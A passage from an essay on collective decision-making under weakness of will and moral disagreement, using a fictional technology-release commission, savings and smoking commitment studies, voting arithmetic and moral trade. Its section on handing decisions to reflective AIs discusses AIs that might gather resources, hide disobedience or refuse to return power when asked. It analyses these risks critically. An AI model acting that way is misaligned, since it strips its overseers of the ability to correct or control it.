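The method of combining people's wishes can even decide the outcome by itself. In one method of bargaining, everyone compares a proposed deal with what would happen if a randomly chosen person became dictator. A note added to the Arbital page in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing the danger in this. Suppose 1% of people genuinely want to create a hell for everybody else. If a good future is worth +1 to the other 99%, an empty one is worth 0 and hell is worth −100, the random dictatorship is worth

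0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The 99% would be slightly better off with nothing, so the 1% could demand every resource in return for not creating hell. In a signed note, Yudkowsky accepts that anyone who would miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, is not reliably clever enough to carry out the plan.

Arbital offers one reason to hope that people could still agree on a fair method. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can both accept that an experiment should settle it. Similarly, people with different values could agree to extrapolate what everyone would want, especially while the result is hard to foresee. Once Dube and Eklund could predict which of them each method would favour, they might argue about the method just as they now argue about the release.

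### Human values in unfamiliar conditions

Wei Dai thinks human values may fail in the same way as machine-learning systems. An image classifier that works well on ordinary photographs can fail on pictures from a new setting, or on pictures someone has altered to fool it. Evolution and upbringing prepared us for a narrow range of situations, and an AI trying to help could give people new powers faster than their moral views could adapt. If it searched for whatever they liked most, it might find something like an extremely addictive game or a persuasive but wrong moral argument.

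Other AIs might deliberately manipulate people. Wei Dai argues that attackers would have an advantage because they can easily check whether the target now behaves as they want. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, which is much harder, and a person who avoided all discussion would stop learning. Manipulation would also favour people with simple aims. Brandt can tell his AI to make him rich, but Eklund's AI would have to protect complicated values that Eklund is still working out.

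Wei Dai wants AI to help people reflect better, but one critic replied that reflection itself is dangerous and that gut feelings guard against it. If a grand theory implies that we must kill a whole class of people, the critic argued, it is good that most people recoil. Wei Dai answered with a case in which gut feelings give little guidance. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem conscious. We might ask whether it is wrong to switch the game off if we save it first, or if identical creatures are living in another copy. Never switching it off could waste resources that might do more good elsewhere. He later suggested that feelings and reasoning should check each other.

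If he is right, idealising people by giving their reasoning complete control over their feelings removes one of the checks. Another researcher was more optimistic about reasoning, pointing out that it has worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. Wei Dai agreed that people might reason their way to correct judgements with enough time and friendly discussion, but thought perhaps only a small fraction would.

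He proposed giving an AI the goal of following idealised humans, such as accurate simulations of people living together in a safe and familiar virtual world. The AI would learn from real people at first, because it could not yet work out what the idealised ones would conclude. If someone later corrupted the real people, the AI might by then be able to stop relying on them, which would protect the original values from manipulation. But real people might also change their minds for good reasons, and an AI that mistook this for corruption would ignore what they had learned.

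One objection was that people in a sheltered world might misjudge situations they have never faced. Christiano replied that the idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their judgement, without the limits of technology or competition that real people face. This reply works for pleasant or harmless experiences, but his critic had in mind experiences such as waterboarding, which someone might need to undergo to understand fully and would still refuse. An idealised person who judged that she ought to go through with it, and then didn't, would be weak-willed in the situation meant to make her judgement reliable.

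Wei Dai also pointed out that idealised people might be selfish. A simulated thinker asked which futures are best might favour those that benefit simulated people like her, rather than the real people she is supposed to represent. Christiano accepted this as one way idealisation could unavoidably distort someone's judgement. Another is that she might realise she was probably in a simulation and behave differently.

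More recently, Wei Dai has argued that moral views depend heavily on competition for status, and that this competition can make people want to protect their views from further change. A plan that extrapolates people's views in the way they wish might then preserve their dogmatism. A long reflection would have the same problem, because its participants could gain status by being the strictest defenders of their group's morality.

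### Reflection that undermines existing values

Learning where values come from can change them. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) give the example of believing that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovering that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. *Evolutionary debunking arguments* claim that natural selection shaped some or all of our values in a similar way, because they helped our ancestors reproduce and not because they were correct.

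Such an argument could end Dube and Eklund's disagreement without any new facts about the technology. Dube gives less weight to people in the future, perhaps because evolution favoured concern for those nearby. If Dube came to distrust the lower weight for that reason, the two might agree. But evolution also explains why people care so much about their own children, and few people would care less about them after learning this. Dale and Saad worry about an AI that learns to reject favouritism towards our own species and then, by the same reasoning, rejects the importance of friends and family. The broadest debunking arguments apply to all moral beliefs, so they would undermine Eklund's view as well as Dube's.

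The problem remains even if there are no moral facts independent of us. Suppose what is right for a person is whatever she would believe is right after fully informed reflection, and she now thinks wasting food is always wrong. If learning the belief's evolutionary origin would lead her to drop it, the belief is mistaken even by that standard. The result of extrapolation therefore depends on how the extrapolated people respond to debunking arguments, which philosophers dispute. Dale and Saad note that the arguments could also change whose preferences count, for instance by casting doubt on preferences that rest on hostility to outsiders. The arguments could even cast doubt on our idea of a fair procedure.

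Dale and Saad recommend building AIs that err toward changing their values too little in response to such arguments. An AI that wrongly gives up a good value might cause an irreversible disaster, whereas people can correct one that wrongly keeps a bad value. This seems right when extinction is possible, but keeping a bad value also harms people. A similarly cautious AI in 1800 might have defended slavery until the people supervising it changed their minds, and some of them would have profited from slavery.

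One proposal is to give power to a "parliament" of AIs with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. This is meant to make a sudden change of values less dangerous. In an imagined test, researchers would train three copies of GPT-4 to answer as a utilitarian, a believer in moral duties and a defender of common sense. They would then give the copies false evidence that evolution explains away the badness of early death, and ask whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget. If each copy had an independent 10% chance of agreeing to the killing, all three would agree in only about one in 1,000 tests. Copies of one model probably share many weaknesses, so the real risk could be much higher.

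Dale and Saad acknowledge that the approach loses much of its appeal when delay is dangerous. If a parliament could not agree on whether to release the technology, it would stay unavailable and people would keep dying of diseases it could cure, which is why Dube voted for release.

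## Designing decisions that tolerate weakness and disagreement

Enhancement may not cure Costa's weakness of will, and Dube and Eklund may still disagree after long reflection. But people have always had to make decisions together despite such problems, and planners can borrow their methods. They can make lapses less likely to affect the outcome and look for outcomes that people with different values will accept.

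### Commitment devices

A commitment device is an arrangement someone makes in advance to penalize a later lapse or prevent it. Odysseus used one when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2005) tested a financial version with a rural bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that locked their money until they reached a date or savings total they had chosen. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account, yet 202 people (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account, including those who refused it, had grown by 411 pesos more than in a control group, or about 80% of their average starting savings. Women who were impatient about immediate rewards but patient about distant ones were especially likely to open the account, as the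 present-bias model predicts for people who know they will be tempted.

Despite the average gain, half of the accounts never received a second deposit, and only 6 of the 62 people who had set a target total reached it within the year. Bank staff visited a third group to encourage saving without offering the account, and average savings in this group were not significantly lower than in the group offered the account. After two and a half years, the gain of the group offered the account over the control group had shrunk to 33% and was no longer statistically significant.

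Some clients may have wanted protection from their families rather than from themselves. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, married women with little bargaining power spent more on goods such as sewing machines after receiving the offer. Costa might also want a device that protected her from, say, a friend who owned shares and kept asking her to vote for release.

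In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a stricter device with the same bank. Smokers could deposit money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Of the 781 smokers offered this, 83 (11%) signed up. The researchers gave everyone a surprise test after a year, when no deposits were at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, in which roughly 9% to 15% had stopped smoking.

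Another group received unpleasant pictures of the effects of smoking to carry in their wallets. The pictures had no detectable effect, which fits the idea that a weak-willed person needs more than a reminder. But fewer than half of those interviewed a year later remembered the pictures and knew where they were, and the contract did not do significantly better than the pictures.

Two-thirds of the people who signed the contract failed the six-month test and lost their deposits, and 21 of the 83 passed the surprise test. An improvement of 3.4 points among 781 people would mean about 27 additional non-smokers. That is more than the number of signers who passed, so the contract's effect on signers can't explain the whole estimate. The offer may have encouraged some people who refused it, or chance may have made the effect look larger than it was.

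*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2016) suggests that these devices often fail because many people know they are weak-willed but underestimate how weak. John let Filipino bank clients choose a plan of regular deposits and a penalty for breaking it. Of those who signed up, 55% broke the plan and paid the penalty, about a day's wage. Most people either stopped right after the first deposit or completed the plan, so bad luck along the way is an unlikely explanation. The penalties were also low, with 80% of people choosing the smallest one the bank allowed.

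The person in the present-bias model needed an immediate penalty above 1.2 to do her duty, because she gave later benefits a weight of only 0.6. If she thought the weight was 0.7, she would expect any penalty above 0.4 to work. She might then set a penalty of 0.5, shirk anyway and incur the penalty as well. Cognitive enhancement could help her predict her own behaviour and choose a larger penalty.

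### How binding oneself can lock in a mistake

Costa could easily learn that the release is safer than she thought, whereas smokers who sign a contract are very unlikely to learn that smoking was good for them. Suppose she agrees in January to give up her fortune if she votes for release, and in June good evidence lowers the estimated risk from 10% to 0.1%. She would have to give up her fortune to do what she now rightly thinks best. Ashraf and colleagues raise a similar worry about their locked savings accounts. The accounts could harm clients who needed the money, so higher savings did not prove that clients were better off.

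Costa could bind herself to a rule instead, such as voting no unless an independent panel puts the risk below 2%. The rule would let her respond to new evidence about the risk, but not to reasons she had failed to anticipate. It would also give the company a motive to bribe the panel.

She could also give her commitment an expiry date. Clients left the money in 109 of the 110 date-limited savings accounts that matured during the first year, so people may keep to a plan voluntarily once it no longer binds them. But many of those accounts held very little, and some clients may not have bothered to close them.

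Whether Costa should bind herself depends on whether she is more likely to give in or to learn something that ought to change her vote. If the chances are 50% and 5% respectively, a binding promise would prevent about ten mistakes for each one it caused. But people deciding what to do with the distant future may be much more likely to learn something important than to give in, so binding commitments are least suitable for questions that people understand poorly.

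### Plans, conflicts of interest and records of conduct

An *implementation intention* is a plan to do a particular thing when a particular cue occurs. Costa might decide, "When the chair asks for my vote, I will read out the statement I signed in January." The cue prompts the action, so she doesn't have to decide again. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled 94 tests of such plans and found that they improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations on average. In an experiment by Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011), about 37% of employees prompted to write down a date and time for a free flu vaccination got vaccinated, compared with 33% of those who received only the clinic times.

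These plans take almost no effort, but they work best against forgetting and delay. A vaccination takes a few minutes, whereas Costa is unlikely to forget her vote, and it could cost her a fortune.

Having decisions made by people who don't stand to gain from them removes a temptation instead of helping anyone resist it. This works for both Brandt and Costa, and neither has to admit to a weakness. The main drawback is lost expertise, because the people who understand a technology best often work for or own part of the company that makes it. A commission could hear their evidence without giving them a vote.

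Selling the shares would not remove every private interest. A commissioner might hope for a job with the company later, or for fame as the person who cured a disease. On some questions everyone has an interest. If the commission had to decide how much living people should sacrifice for people not yet born, every possible commissioner would be one of the living people affected.

Planners can also choose people with a good record of resisting temptation. Suppose they observe each candidate facing 20 small temptations. A candidate who gives in to one in five has only about a 1% chance of a clean record (0.8²⁰), but a candidate who gives in to one in fifty has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰). The test therefore detects people who lapse often but misses most of those who lapse rarely. The results are also weak evidence of how people would respond to much larger temptations, and Brandt would behave well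 as long as he knew someone was watching.

### How many lapses a committee can absorb

Suppose all five commissioners judge that the release is wrong, but each has a 20% chance of voting for it anyway because of the shares. If their lapses are independent, the chance that at least three lapse is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

A single decision-maker would approve the release 20% of the time, but the committee would do so only 5.8% of the time. If the commissioners all lapse together, for instance because the same jump in the share price tempts them all, the chance is 20% again, however many members the committee has. A close cohort of enhanced people could easily share such temptations.

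| Chance that each member lapses | Majority of five lapses, independently | Majority of nine lapses, independently | Everyone lapses together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.09% | 10% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 2.0% | 20% |
| 60% | 68% | 73% | 60% |

As the last row shows, adding members makes things worse when the temptation is so strong that most people give in.

These figures assume that nobody honestly favours the release. If Dube does, two lapses among the other four are enough to approve it, and the chance rises from 5.8% to 18%. If two commissioners honestly favour it, one lapse among the other three is enough, and the chance rises to 49%. Disagreement about values therefore makes a committee more vulnerable to weakness of will, even if its members are no weaker.

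The commission could require four votes for release instead of three. If all five members judged the release wrong, this would cut the chance of approval through independent lapses to 0.7%. But people can also lapse by refusing to do something they think is right, perhaps because they fear blame. Suppose all five think the release is right and each has a 20% chance of losing their nerve. The release would pass 94% of the time by simple majority, 74% if it needed four votes, and 33% if it needed all five. A higher threshold makes sense only when a wrongful release would be much worse than a wrongful refusal.

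### Voting, moral parliaments and compromise

None of these measures gives Dube and Eklund a way to handle their disagreement. A vote would settle the matter without either of them changing their mind, but an ordinary majority vote ignores how much people care. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority could ban things it cares little about but a minority values highly. They give the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries ban. They add that people may vote to show loyalty to a group instead of considering the reasons.

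They also point out that a procedure for giving people what they want can produce a different result from one for combining their best guesses about what is right. Dube gives a future life a tenth of the weight of a present one. If that weighting is a preference, a fair procedure should partly satisfy it, but if it is Dube's estimate of a moral fact, it makes more sense to combine it with other people's estimates.

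In a *moral parliament*, each moral view has seats in proportion to its support, and imaginary delegates bargain over what to do. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, suggests that AIs should make decisions this way if there are no moral facts. In the example given there, people's views after ideal reflection divide as follows:

- 50% are totalists, who judge a population by its total welfare.
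- 30% hold a person-affecting view, which in its usual form sees no moral reason to create additional happy people.
- 20% hold a critical-level view, on which an additional life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a certain level.

A view's influence may not match its share of seats. Suppose the totalists hold 50% of the seats, two other groups hold 30% and 20%, and decisions need more than half the votes. The totalists need one ally, and either group will do, so the group with 20% is as powerful as the group with 30%. Neither can win anything without the totalists, who could ignore both if they had one more percentage point. One remedy would be to pick the winner by lottery, giving each view a chance equal to its share of seats. The totalists would then have a reason to bargain, since they would otherwise lose half the time. But somebody would still have to decide which views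 deserved seats, and nobody knows how people's views would divide after reflection.

Bargaining can also lead people to an option that none of them proposed at first. In the earlier example, the release would save 1 million people now but carry a 10% risk of killing 50 million later. Suppose two years of safety work would reduce the risk to 1%, but 200,000 of the people the technology could have saved would die during the delay. The table gives the expected result by each commissioner's own standards, counted in present lives.

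| | Dube | Eklund |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1,000,000 − 500,000 = +500,000 | 1,000,000 − 5,000,000 = −4,000,000 |
| Release after two years | 800,000 − 50,000 = +750,000 | 800,000 − 500,000 = +300,000 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

Both prefer to wait, although neither has changed their values. Dube would accept the delay if it caused fewer than 450,000 deaths, and Eklund would accept it if it caused up to 500,000. At 600,000, both would reject it and return to their original positions.

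Kappel (2018), in *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, considers what people should do when they have run out of such options. A compromise in Kappel's sense is a policy between the ones each side prefers, which people can accept without changing their moral views. Simon May argues that people can have only pragmatic reasons to compromise, such as keeping the peace. He reasons that if Dube has correctly worked out which policy is best all things considered, Dube can't also have most reason to choose a different one. Kappel replies that disagreement can itself affect which policy is best, because respecting and including the people who disagree may be morally important.

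Their dispute affects how long a compromise is likely to last. If people have only pragmatic reasons to compromise, a group that becomes powerful enough to ignore its opponents no longer has much reason to keep its word. Kappel's reasons would still apply after a change in power, though a weak-willed majority might not act on them. Those reasons do not determine where between the two sides a fair compromise lies.

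### Moral trade and threats

People can also trade across issues. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about littering. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. This is a *moral trade*, an exchange that makes the world better by each party's own moral standards.

They think the gains could be enormous in the distant future. Suppose most people have ordinary moral views, while a smaller group are utilitarians who want as much total welfare as possible. The larger group could turn the Milky Way into its ideal society, and the utilitarians could have all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would get a future almost as good, by its own standards, as if it controlled everything.

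The trade works because the first group has little use for more than one galaxy. Two groups that both want as many galaxies as possible have less to offer each other. They might still find something that satisfies both. For example, if one group values happiness and the other values wisdom, they could create beings who are very happy and very wise. But similar values can make trade harder. Two people who think worship is the most important thing in life but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. So even if reflection made people's values more similar, it might not make them easier to satisfy at the same time.

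The timing of the bargain also matters, because people who are not yet rich may happily give up distant galaxies for comfort and security at home. Once they have all the comfort they can use, they may want the galaxies too. Trade also depends on people keeping their word, which weak-willed people may fail to do. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make contracts that nobody can break, but the commissioners would not have them.

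Threats could destroy the gains. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats. The future loses at most 2% of its potential value if bad things count only as much as good ones, but it is worse than nothing if bad things count 100 times as much. Threats can also do harm when nobody carries them out, because the people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats and may lose most of their resources to those who do. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they have not studied threats in depth, and they doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

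The commission would face the same problem on a small scale. If the commissioners gave up their shares but Abbas kept her mistaken view, Brandt would have the deciding vote. He could threaten to vote for release unless Eklund paid him. A rule against trading votes would stop this, but it would also stop Eklund from supporting a hospital Dube wanted in exchange for Dube's vote to delay the release.

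### Reversible steps and delay

If people can undo a decision, a weak or mistaken vote does less harm. The commission could first allow the technology in one region, or for one disease, and stop if something went wrong. This would also give Abbas evidence about the true risk. But it works only if the danger appears early and people can contain it. A five-year trial may produce no evidence about a disaster that would happen a century later.

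Delay keeps both options open, but sick people die while the commission waits. Delay also gives commissioners more opportunities to lapse. If the commission reviews the release every year for ten years, and the chance that a majority gives in is 5.8% each time, the chance that it gives in at least once is 1 − 0.942¹⁰, or about 45%. The commission can correct a wrongful refusal the following year, but a wrongful release may be permanent.

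One solution is to require two votes for release, six months apart. If the lapses were independent, the chance of two wrongful majorities in a row would be about 0.3%. This protects well against a passing temptation, such as a sudden rise in the share price or a persuasive visitor. But Costa's shares would tempt her just as much the second time, so the commission would also have to take them away.

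### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

A more radical proposal is to transfer most high-stakes decisions from people to AIs that examine moral arguments and sometimes change their values in response. A utilitarian writer who uses the pen name Bentham's Bulldog developed it as a visiting scholar at Forethought. Such AIs might decide faster and more intelligently than people. They might also be more virtuous, because their builders could aim directly at compassion and honesty, whereas no moral aim guided human evolution.

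People could take advice from wise AIs and keep the final decision, but Bentham's Bulldog expects weakness of will to make them ignore advice they don't like. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give away most of their money, rarely change their behaviour. Letting people veto a wiser AI's decisions would be like letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves.

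Under the proposal, people would need strong evidence that the AIs were not hiding their aims before handing over power. The AIs would also need philosophical skill, stable preferences and a good record on smaller decisions, such as running a company. Governments could require AIs from several companies to agree on a plan, and investigators could check for collusion. If the handover came early, a legal procedure should allow people to take back control. People might also keep the solar system for themselves and let the AIs direct the rest of the universe, much as in the trade over galaxies.

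The comparison with chess works only if everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A beginner and Carlsen both want checkmate, but Dube and Eklund disagree about what would be a good result. Bentham's Bulldog is right, however, that we should compare AI rule with how people actually govern. People have a long record of terrible moral mistakes, so an AI could be far from perfect and still do better.

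But Wei Dai argued in 2025 that making an AI safe to trust may conflict with making it good at philosophy. Nobody has settled what values are or whether there are moral facts, so a philosophically competent AI should be uncertain about both, and therefore can't be sure that doing what people want is right. If there are moral facts, they may require something else. If an agent's real values are those it would hold after reflection, the AI's real values may differ from ours. Such an AI would have a reason to gather resources and keep its own options open until it knew more.

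Training an AI to be obedient might therefore damage its philosophical reasoning. The AI might learn to deny that there are moral facts, or to discuss moral uncertainty without applying it to its own values. It might also conclude that it should not always obey people, and hide this.

One reply to Wei Dai is that separate systems could do the different jobs. One would do philosophical research without aims of its own, another would plan on people's behalf, and the rest would be tools that followed instructions. This might avoid the conflict, but people would have to act on the research themselves, and Bentham's Bulldog expects them to fail at that.

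Some of the safeguards depend on obedience, even if the AIs are supposed to do what is right rather than obey, as Bentham's Bulldog could answer. The AIs would have to answer honestly during tests and give back power when people asked for it. People would be most likely to ask when they strongly disagreed with what the AIs were doing, which is when an AI that was confident it was right would have the most reason to refuse.

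It is also unclear who could judge whether an AI was virtuous. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best people, and designing tests of philosophical skill. But philosophers agree on the right moral theory barely more often than they would by chance, so a test that gave marks for the correct theory would mostly reward agreement with whoever wrote it. A test of reasoning alone would be fairer, but it might not measure virtue, since ethics professors reason well about morality and still behave much like other professors.

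Bentham's Bulldog also thinks that AIs are already nicer and friendlier than people. Friendliness is weak evidence of virtue, since people in the experiments on flattery preferred the AI that took their side. In the experiments on delegation, language models were much more willing than people to follow dishonest instructions, though this may not be true of newer models. A long record of good conduct would be better evidence, but an AI that ran a company well while its owners could switch it off might behave differently once nobody could switch it off.

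Requiring several AIs to agree would help if their faults were independent. But companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so the models could share a moral error without colluding. Their agreement would then be little reassurance that the decision was right.

### Applying the measures to the commission

The table shows what each measure could do for the five commissioners and which failings it would leave.

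| Measure | What it could do | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment device | Makes it too expensive for Costa to give in | Abbas's error, Brandt's indifference and the disagreement between Dube and Eklund |
| Implementation intention | Helps Costa if she would otherwise hesitate | The same three failings, and Costa's wish for the money |
| Taking away the shares | Frees Costa from temptation and removes Brandt's reason to vote for release | Abbas's error, unless the money caused it, and the disagreement |
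| Selection by record | Keeps out people who often lapse | Rare lapses, honest errors and the disagreement |
| Requiring four votes | Stops three lapses from deciding the vote | Temptations that everyone shares, and the disagreement |
| Moral parliament or moral trade | Helps Dube and Eklund find a policy they both prefer | Abbas's error, Costa's weakness and Brandt's willingness to make threats |
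| Delay or a limited trial | Gives Abbas time to learn the true risk and engineers time to reduce it | Costa's temptation, which returns at every review, and disagreement about the cost of waiting |
| Handing the decision to AIs | Takes the vote away from all five | Weakness and disagreement among the people who choose and test the AIs |

No single measure deals with every failing, so the commission needs several, and their order matters. It should take away the shares first, because the temptation they create could distort every later step. It should then give Abbas the evidence about the risk. If she accepts it, she, Costa and Eklund will vote against immediate release, and Brandt will no longer have the deciding vote. Dube will then have good reason to look for a compromise, and can propose the two-year delay with Eklund. They will need only one more vote for a majority.

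This could work without anyone on the commission becoming more intelligent or strong-willed, but only if safety work can reduce the risk with trade-offs that both Dube and Eklund will accept. If it can't, the commission will reject the release by three votes to two, or four to one if Brandt also votes against it. Dube will have lost without making any mistake that the others could point out, and people will go on dying of diseases that the technology could have cured.
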